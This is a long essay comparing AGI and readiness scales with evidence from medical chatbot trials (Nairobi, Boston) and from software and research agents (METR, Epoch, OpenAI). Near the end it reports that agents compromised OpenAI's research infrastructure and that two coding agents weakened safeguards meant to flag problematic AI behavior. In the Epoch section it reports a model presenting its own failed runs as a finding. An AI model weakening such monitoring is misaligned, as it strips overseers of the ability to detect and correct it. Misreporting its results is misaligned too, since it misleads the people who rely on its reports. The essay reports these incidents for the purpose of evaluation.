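His companion paper, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for the gates. AAI-1's requirements include at least three tools and at least 60% success with them when conditions shift mildly. For AAI-2, the rate of improvement must stay above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain, and auditors must be able to inspect the changes. One AAI-3 condition runs for at least 30 days, and testers must publish its threshold for improvement before the audit period starts. NASA similarly makes engineers write down the relevant environment before they test in it.

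The durations improve on a one-off exam. NASA graded its plasma engine TRL 4 after runs of no more than three minutes, and an AI system that has worked for only a few minutes at a time deserves similar caution. But a thirty-day run on a bench would still be a laboratory test.

### Where an agent works and where it was tested

Two other scales include real-world settings, in different ways.

*How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes three levels. "Embryonic" AGI matches or beats people on specific benchmark tasks, "Superhuman" AGI surpasses them in real-world scenarios, and "Ultimate" AGI also improves itself without human help. The step from the first level to the second is therefore partly a change of setting, from benchmarks to the real world. In the paper's driving example, first-level vehicles work in controlled surroundings or need a person in an emergency,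 while second-level vehicles cope with complex roads and emergencies.

Feng and colleagues don't describe a test for the change, and they call their definitions high-level and abstract. They also require a second-level system to be ready to solve real tasks "without any human intervention". A strict reading would disqualify the insurer's trial in which a clerk checks each decision before it goes out, although such a trial is the safest way to collect the evidence. One of their few examples of a system at this level plays Go, where a test match is practically the same as real use.

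Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents on four scales in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Their generality scale runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, through G.1 for a single specialty and G.3 for several domains that call on different abilities, to G.5 for the whole range of human cognitive tasks. The scale doesn't include a percentile, a sample of tasks or a test setting.

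Another of their scales, "efficacy", does refer to environments. It combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with the kind of surroundings it acts in, which may be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. These describe where an agent operates, not where anyone tested it, though they resemble the laboratory, relevant and operational environments of the readiness levels. An agent with complete control of a simulation gets E.3, and so does one with slight influence in the physical world. The grade measures how much harm the agent could do. A badly tested robot would get a higher grade when its owner moved it from a simulator to the physical world, without any new evidence that it worked.

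Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade real systems on the four scales by describing what each one does, not by citing a test record. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, gets G.3 for generality and E.3 for efficacy, and a Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 and E.4. But they are clearer than most about what is being graded, noting that the same underlying model can have a very different profile in another environment or with other tools. They see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. NASA follows similar reasoning when it lowers a proven part to TRL 5 because its surroundings have changed.

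### A 2026 scale built on the setting

The nine-level scale behind *RAIL* (August 2026), a program that grades AI technologies from written descriptions, does name a test setting. Its levels differ mainly in the environment where the evidence was produced. Levels 1 to 4 correspond to the laboratory, 5 and 6 to relevant or simulated operational conditions, and 7 to 9 to the operational environment. To reach level 5, developers must validate the technology in a relevant environment on real, representative data from the intended use, and report measures that matter to the application as well as the usual machine-learning scores. The crucial step is the change from tidy research data to noisy real data.

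RAIL's developers considered grading technologies by reported performance but chose the test environment instead, because a good benchmark score doesn't directly make a technology ready for use. The environment was also a practical choice, since a program can usually find it in a written description and its categories mean much the same from one field to another. The AGI scales, by contrast, grade performance and mostly leave out the environment.

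The US defense department, by contrast, finds environment perhaps the hardest characteristic to interpret. The two views are compatible, because it is easy to spot the words "tested in a warehouse" in a report and much harder to judge whether that warehouse had the crowding, bad labels and broken scanners of the warehouses where the system will operate. RAIL can be used to identify the stated setting, but judging how realistic it was depends on what the developers chose to write.

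RAIL doesn't measure progress toward AGI, and it would be hard to adapt for that because its Level 5 refers to "the target use case", and a general system has no single one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) has the same limit, though its idea of readiness is broader and covers whether an organization can deploy an agent safely, lawfully and accountably. The paper separates readiness from capability, meaning what the agent can do under test, and ties readiness to "a defined production scope". An insurer can define such a scope in a page or two, but a company that claims AGI would have to define one for most of the work that people do.

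### The scales compared

The table puts the four questions to each scale, starting with the 2023 Levels.

| Scale | Unit | Setting | Pass mark | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, 2023 | "Model" or "system", with tools left open | None | Percentile of skilled adults; share of tasks left open | None required |
| OpenAI's five stages, 2024 (Axios) | Not specified | None; several days of activity for Agents | A short description, such as human-level problem-solving | None |
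| Feng and colleagues, 2024 | An AI system working without human intervention from Level 2 | Benchmarks at Level 1, "real-world scenarios" from Level 2 | Better than people | None |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | An agent with its tools, in a given deployment | None for generality; efficacy grades the place of operation | A described range of domains | None; grades follow from a description |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A model, with suspicion of workarounds such as search | None, though some memory tasks take days | Points for ten abilities, with AGI at 100% | A grader's scores for each ability |
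| Chojecki, 2025 | An agent with a fixed budget | Test batteries with controlled changes; periods of 7 and 30 days in the companion paper | A threshold on the worst battery in every family | Changes open to audit from AAI-2; no system tested yet |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026 | The whole system with its tools | None named; in effect a laboratory | Percentile of educated adults on ten faculties, not tied to a level | Independent audit and estimates of uncertainty; no system tested yet |
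| *RAIL*, 2026 (not an AGI scale) | An AI technology for one intended use | Laboratory, relevant or operational, depending on the level | Evidence from the environment of that level | A written description |

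## Medical chatbots: exam questions, simulated patients and working clinics

Most AGI scales grade a system without specifying where it must be tested. Medicine is a good field for judging how much that matters. Researchers have tested medical chatbots on written questions, with members of the public and in working clinics, and the results changed with the setting.

### Exam questions and graded conversations

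A medical exam question is the easiest of these tests. It gives the patient's examination findings, leaves out most of the irrelevant details and lists the possible answers. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of language models in medical conversations, reports that most of the models' accuracy on such questions comes from exploiting the answer choices.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests models on written replies instead of multiple-choice answers. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write its 5,000 scenarios, each ending with a user message that the model must answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that a second model, GPT-4.1, marks each reply against criteria that doctors wrote for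 that conversation, such as a fact the reply must include. The score is the share of available points that the reply earns. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a later version, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases in which the user is a clinician.

The scores below, out of 100, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company revised on September 22, 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
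|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI subtracts points for long replies because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 fell by about 3.5 points.

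A score of 64.7 is the share of criteria met, not the percentage of patients who would get correct advice or of doctors the model would outperform. It depends heavily on the choice of conversations, since the same model gets 95.5 on one variant and 36.6 on another. Small differences between models also depend on the test setup. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a HealthBench Professional score of 63.4 for the model and 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI had tested itself. OpenAI then found that it had misconfigured the test of its own model. The correction was 1.3 points, about half of the published gap.

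HealthBench is a laboratory test because the conversation stops once the model has replied. Nobody answers the model's questions or acts on its advice, so the scores are evidence at about TRL 4. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, has 100 cases in which an AI agent must work with electronic health records. The graders check, among other things, whether the record ended up in the right state. If the record system is a realistic copy, this is closer to the software version of TRL 5, though there is still no patient to talk to.

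### Simulated patients

In *MedRoundsQA*, a program plays the patient, and the doctor has up to 20 turns to question it. Resident physicians and language models worked through the same 60 difficult cases. The residents diagnosed 48% of them correctly and the models 27%, although the models averaged about twelve turns and the residents about seven.

Other results with simulated patients are better. Google's medical chatbot AMIE, which its developers optimized for clinical conversation, matched or beat primary care doctors in consultations with trained patient actors, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). *MedPI* (2026) tested general-purpose models in simulated consultations. GPT-5 was among the stronger models on core medical competence but still fell well below what safe deployment would require. The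 difference is probably due in part to what was tested, because AMIE has instructions that take it through a consultation in phases.

A simulated patient reproduces one stressing condition of real consultations, since the facts arrive only in answer to questions. That puts these tests on the border between a laboratory and a relevant environment. They leave out much of what real patients bring, including the anxiety, unpredictable symptoms and varying ability to understand health information that Brodeur and colleagues mention.

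### The public with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues tested chatbots in a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public, using written medical scenarios (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. Participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

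The study counts as a test in a relevant environment because its users had no medical training and had to decide what to type and how to interpret the reply, the condition most likely to make a medical chatbot fail. The illnesses were fictional, so it wasn't a test in an operational environment.

The change of setting also changed what was tested, from a model alone to a model and a person together. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether people left out important symptoms, the models failed to ask about them, or people disregarded a correct answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* concentrates on the early part of the conversation, when someone has to turn a patient's worry into a medical problem. Doctors do this by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their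 final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. When a model receives a complete written scenario, most of the history-taking has already been done.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which also used simulated scenarios with online participants, acknowledges that the stakes were lower than in real use and that emotional responses may have been weaker. Such scenarios could overestimate or underestimate how well a chatbot would do with real patients. A frightened person may describe symptoms badly, but someone who is actually ill can answer a follow-up question that the written scenario doesn't cover. The same study found that the chatbots' weaknesses in structuring a conversation and responding sensitively were more apparent in longer exchanges, so a test that grades a single reply would tend to miss them.

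Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer models may do much better with untrained users, but HealthBench scores can't show whether they do, because the benchmark involves no real users who might get confused. Researchers were still citing the 2024 models' result in September 2026, and repeating the study with current models would be more useful than gaining another point on a benchmark.

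Sumant Ranji, who directs a center for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at present. He writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test is performance in real-world triage. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people already ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, but deployment on that scale is not a test of its performance.

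### Two studies in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. While the officers type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but makes every decision. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would have missed "on any other day".

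Researchers have studied AI Consult twice in live use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a rollout in which Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging alerts that the clinicians couldn't see. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial with patient health as its main outcome. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

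| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 30 to April 18, 2025 | April 22 to July 16, 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits in 15 clinics | 9,691 patients in 16 clinics |
| Clinicians | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
| Quality of care, as judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
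| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better about a week later, against 4.3% without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days in 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool |
| Significant difference for patients? | No | No |

Both studies took place in the operational environment, with real patients, the clinics' own record system and staff on ordinary shifts. This exposed faults that earlier testing had missed. Before the rollout, Penda's staff had tried hard to break the tool and had fixed a fault that made red alerts pop up repeatedly. But when they watched clinicians at work, they found that the tool often answered too slowly to be useful. Response times had risen sharply because so many clinicians were using it at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average below three seconds.

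During the first month Penda also revised the model's instructions, because some alerts recommended tests that its clinics didn't offer. From March 1, Penda coached clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient left for the pharmacy, when any alert came too late.

Clinicians were also ignoring alerts. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed a champion for the tool in each clinic and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. One infant with fever and low oxygen died during the first month of the rollout after the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen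 them, because the alerts did not always appear then.

The error rates in the table cover only March 1 to April 18, while this work with clinicians was under way. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so most of the improvement probably came from the software around it and the people using it.

The 2025 figures call for caution, partly because OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and supplied several co-authors. The doctors who reviewed the visits didn't know which clinicians had the tool, but they agreed with each other only moderately about what counted as an error. They judged visits from the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. When GPT-4.1 did the reviewing, it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with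 the doctors' 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because a language model was grading notes that a language model had guided.

The 2026 trial went beyond the notes and measured treatment failure. Raw failure rates were slightly lower for clinicians without the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with it. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is possible and a large one is unlikely. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a bigger effect, and treatment failure was rarer than they expected. Detecting modest differences in hospital stays or deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

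This is a common difficulty in medical trials of AI. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a choice between outcomes that researchers can easily attribute to the AI and more clinically meaningful outcomes, such as deaths, which many other things affect. Patients' reports can mislead too. In the 2025 study, patients whose clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those prescribed appropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

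Clinicians in the trial also left much good advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of those cases.

Neither study gives much evidence about rare harms or about clinics unlike Penda's, which belong to one urban private network with regular audits. Both also tested a model that is now old. OpenAI reports that its models' HealthBench performance doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3, and o3 is well behind GPT-6 Astra. A trial that ended in July 2025 did not appear until June 2026, so the most realistic evidence will usually be about a model that developers have since replaced.

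### Real patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Unlike in Nairobi, the patients dealt with the AI directly. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). A hundred adults with an urgent care appointment first described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. A doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript before the appointment.

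The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, though in three cases they added a clarification or correction. Eight weeks later, reviewers read the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Other doctors, who weren't told which plans came from AMIE, rated its lists of diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' doctors, but its treatment plans less practical and less cost-effective. The patients' doctors had some advantage, since they saw the patients themselves and could read AMIE's transcript first.

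The study is a supervised trial in an operational environment, like the insurance trial in which a clerk checks each decision, but it covers a narrow use. The researchers excluded mental health complaints, pregnant patients and anyone who could use only a phone. Even so, two patients turned out during the chat to want help with a different problem from the one in their chart, one with a pregnancy and one with their mental health. Simulated patients following a script would not have raised a different problem.

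Halfway through, the chats became so slow that the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team expected only a minimal loss of quality. The 90% figure therefore combines results from both models. Penda had also put speed first when it chose GPT-4o, reasoning that late advice does not help a clinician. A working clinic might therefore not use the model with the best benchmark score.

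### Whether interface faults count

A defender of benchmark scores can reply that slow software, badly timed alerts and vague users are problems with the interface, and that the model had the medical ability all along. The Penda results partly support this, since the effect on treatment errors grew about threefold while the underlying model stayed the same.

The reply works less well for conversations. In *MedRoundsQA*, residents used the same interface as the models and questioned the same simulated patient but diagnosed far more cases, so bad software can't explain the gap. Finding out what the patient has left out is part of a doctor's skill. It overlaps with the metacognitive abilities that Morris and colleagues require of a general system, such as knowing when to ask for help.

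Researchers can put a doctor in the chatbot's place, with the same text box and the same users, to help find out whether a failure comes from the system or from its interface and users. If the doctor also fails, the interface or the user is probably to blame. If the doctor succeeds, the system lacks an ability that the job needs. Researchers can also compare chatbot designs. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google randomly assigned people with an upcoming appointment to either a structured agent or a chatbot with minimal instructions, to test how much the design of the conversation contributes.

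The distinction matters less to a buyer, because a clinic that installs a tool gets its delays along with its knowledge, and both affect patients.

### What "Expert" would mean for a medical chatbot

The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* extends the claim to doctors with unlimited time and web access. This is a stronger comparison than a HealthBench score alone, because it includes doctors. But on the Levels of AGI scale, beating the typical doctor would make a system only Competent. An Expert system would have to perform at least as well as 90% of doctors, and the grade would cover only the kind of task tested.

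The Nairobi studies compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so they measured how much it helped, not its percentile among clinicians. Shadow mode could come closer to measuring that. A model could write its own plan for each live visit without showing it to the clinician, and a panel could grade both plans without knowing which was which. Penda's shadow mode already logged red alerts that might have prevented errors in the care of three patients, one of whom died. But the model would still be working from a history that a clinician had taken, so its grade wouldn't show whether it could replace a clinician.

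Anyone who grades a medical chatbot as Expert therefore has to state who supplies the facts. The 2024 models in Bean and colleagues' study would need two grades for the same task, as DALL-E 2 did. They would get one grade when a researcher enters the whole scenario and a much lower one when a member of the public describes it. The lower grade is the relevant one for a patient deciding whether to rely on the chatbot.

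## Software and research agents: benchmark, expert review and live work

Software offers even more evidence than medicine about how results change with the setting, because programmers already hand whole tasks to AI agents and a computer can check much of the result. AI companies also use agents in their own research, which mostly involves writing code and running experiments. An agent's grade depends more on who judges its work and who chooses its tasks than on who supplies the facts, which heavily affected chatbots' grades in the medical studies.

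### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a *patch*, a code change meant to solve the problem. An automated grader then runs tests on the patch. A score of 60% does not show that an agent could solve 60% of such problems in a working project.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked this with four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts. They worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the problems; 265 of the patches had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Claude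 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-5 from OpenAI.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. Because reviewers disagree about what is good enough, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treats that figure as the ceiling, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

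Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project's main code.

To check whether the maintainers were too strict, METR tried a lower pass mark, counting any patch that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that standard, but the models still scored about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

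The maintainers' reasons for rejecting a patch varied in seriousness. Some patches were long-winded or ignored the project's coding standards. Others solved the problem but broke something else, and some passed the tests but contained bugs or didn't solve the problem at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that didn't work. On many problems where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus's patches failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code quality was better. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

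Each agent wrote its patch once, in the same isolated conditions, and METR changed only the judge between the two grades. The stricter pass mark was enough to cut the score by about half. When Bean and colleagues gave medical chatbots to the public, both the tested unit and the setting changed, so it was hard to tell what had caused the drop in their scores.

Automated tests can also be too strict. Developers write them to check one particular change, as OpenAI points out, so they can reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one.

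METR doesn't conclude that the agents lacked the ability to write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. The problems were old, so maintainers may have recognized the human patches, and the maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that projects normally run. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the agents to pass.

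The human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the results provide little evidence about larger pieces of work. They also provide little evidence about agents released since 2025. METR found some evidence that benchmark scores were rising about ten points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference is not significant among models that led the field when released.

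In readiness terms, the agents had worked in a laboratory environment. Under the Department of Defense's software standard, solving real and representative problems outside the project's own systems is evidence for TRL 4. The maintainers added one of the conditions most likely to make an agent fail in real use, a reader who will have to look after the code for years. That moves the evidence part of the way toward a relevant environment, though the agent could not respond to the reader.

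### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, drew its test from its own staff's work. It described the method as picking tasks that people do regularly, having AI attempt them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried this on his own job, and the agents failed every task.

By October, Epoch had expanded the test to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models received its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

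For each task, a rubric lists what Epoch would look for in an employee's work, and the score is the percentage of those items that the model's output meets. At 100%, Epoch would be content to automate the task. The two highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes as "still a failed task". Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

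A model that scores 65% may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't measure how close it is to doing the job. A research report that meets 19 of 20 rubric items scores 95%, but nobody can use it if the missing item is that the main finding is correct. GPT-6 Astra made a similar error in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

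Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

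The 17-point gap between two models that tie on the index is a problem even for someone who uses benchmarks only to rank models. A buyer relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for work like Epoch's. The true gap could be smaller, because luck may have affected scores based on a few tasks with one attempt each, and the rubrics reflect one organization's taste.

No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but it leaves only tasks they fail. So the result doesn't show that AI can do none of Epoch's work, and a score on the remaining tasks will understate how much it can do.

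Epoch's test is a relevant environment for this kind of research work. The tasks were real, the models had to find their own context and use ordinary office tools, and the organization that needed the work set the pass mark. The Department of Defense asks how a test differed from real use. In this test, the models could not ask a colleague what a request meant, revise a draft after comments, or do the second task better because of the first, as a new employee can. Those opportunities might eliminate some of the models' failures, but a busy colleague might miss others, such as mistaking a faulty setup for a discovery.

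### Developers with AI tools

Before it turned to maintainers, METR studied live work in a randomized trial, published in 2025, with experienced open-source developers. Using AI tools slowed the developers down. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

The maintainer review makes the slowdown a little easier to understand, as METR notes. In an invented example, a developer needs 60 minutes to write a change, and 20 minutes to request one from an AI tool and check it. If half of the AI's changes pass the tests and all of those are good enough to use, the developer spends 20 minutes on every task and another 60 on half of them. The average is 50 minutes, which saves ten. But if maintainers would accept only half of the changes that pass, the AI's change is good enough a quarter of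 the time. The average then rises to 65 minutes, so the tool slows the developer down despite a benchmark score of 50%.

Like the Nairobi studies, the trial tested people using a tool, so it can't establish what an agent would do alone. Its advantage is random assignment. In ordinary use, developers turn to AI when they expect it to help, so a comparison of tasks done with and without it would partly reflect that choice.

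Random assignment gets harder as the tools improve. A developer who expects an agent to finish a job in ten minutes may not want to submit it to a trial that could require doing it by hand. If developers hold such jobs back, the trial covers only the tasks where AI helps least and will underestimate the benefit. The 2025 trial also used tools that are now very old, so its result is better evidence of the gap between benchmarks and real work than of how much current agents help developers.

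### OpenAI's agents at OpenAI

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. One alternative to building harder tests is to observe agents in use. OpenAI did this with agents used by its own research staff and published the results in September and November 2026.

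The November figures measure how often agents finished a task from a researcher without anyone stepping in. The tasks are grouped by OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need. The table combines those figures, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), with August usage figures from OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

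| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours, finished without intervention | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours, finished without intervention | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agent use per day by the median researcher, at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent use per day at the 90th percentile of researchers, at list prices | More than $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

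The usage figures show how much researchers rely on agents, but they are poor evidence of the agents' ability. OpenAI says the increase may have several causes, including a shift to more expensive models.

Agents' success varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, they finished without help an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. A summary of Udinmwen's article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate. This overstates failure, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person had helped.

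The overall success rate also depends heavily on which tasks researchers give the agents. Suppose they gave agents only those two kinds of work, and the success rate on each stayed the same. If monitoring had gone from none of the tasks in March to 39% in October, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46%, which is nearly all of the reported rise.

The real mix is more varied, and newer models surely account for part of the rise. But the direction of the example is plausible, since OpenAI reported that monitoring was among the fastest-growing uses of agents between January and August. The company also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, and the success rate would then understate how much the agents had improved.

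The success rates also depend on how success is judged. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded on tasks whose actual outcomes could be checked, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 40 sessions in 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. Checking against real outcomes is a sensible precaution, since the models in Epoch's test preferred their own work to better human work, and an AI judge might overrate agents' work in the same way.

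In interviews, OpenAI's staff complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. Such answers are evidence of how much people value agents, but METR's trial showed that experts' expectations about the benefits of AI tools can be wrong.

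Live work also exposed faults that success rates don't measure, because an agent can finish its task and still do damage along the way. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. EconoTimes reports that in October OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Operational tests are meant to find such problems, but the tests themselves can do a lot of damage if nobody has contained the agent first.

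### The automated research intern

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition resembles Agents, the third of OpenAI's five stages, whose systems can work for several days, but the company backed the new claim with data.

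Most of the evidence came from using the agents in live work. By mid-August, the research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. Fewer of them were asking for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. The classifier's success rates generally rose between January and July.

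The fall in requests for help could only be observed in an operational environment. A benchmark can measure how many infrastructure problems an agent solves, but not whether researchers would trust it enough to stop asking their colleagues.

The definition is weaker than the evidence. The words "can carry out" don't specify a setting or a success rate, so OpenAI could have claimed the milestone from a sealed test. An intern that finishes a three-day task once in ten tries would meet the definition, as would one that finishes nine times in ten, though a manager would want to know which it was.

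The phrase "under human direction" is just as vague. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. Those are the longest tasks whose results OpenAI discusses in the September text, and they would take a person a day at most, not a few days. An agent might well complete a three-day task if a researcher corrected it every few hours. But the researcher would then be doing much of what makes a three-day task harder than a series of short ones, such as noticing on the second day that the first day's result was wrong.

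It also isn't clear which system passed. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the research intern he had wanted. But OpenAI's published success rates run only to July, when it was still training Astra-class models, so they must mostly reflect the earlier models its researchers were using, along with how those researchers divided up work and stepped in.

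Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Applicants for EU research projects also rate their own readiness levels, while NASA and the Department of Defense avoid this by using assessors from outside the team. OpenAI published its definition and described its methods, so outsiders can dispute them, but they can't inspect the tasks, which are the company's own unpublished research.

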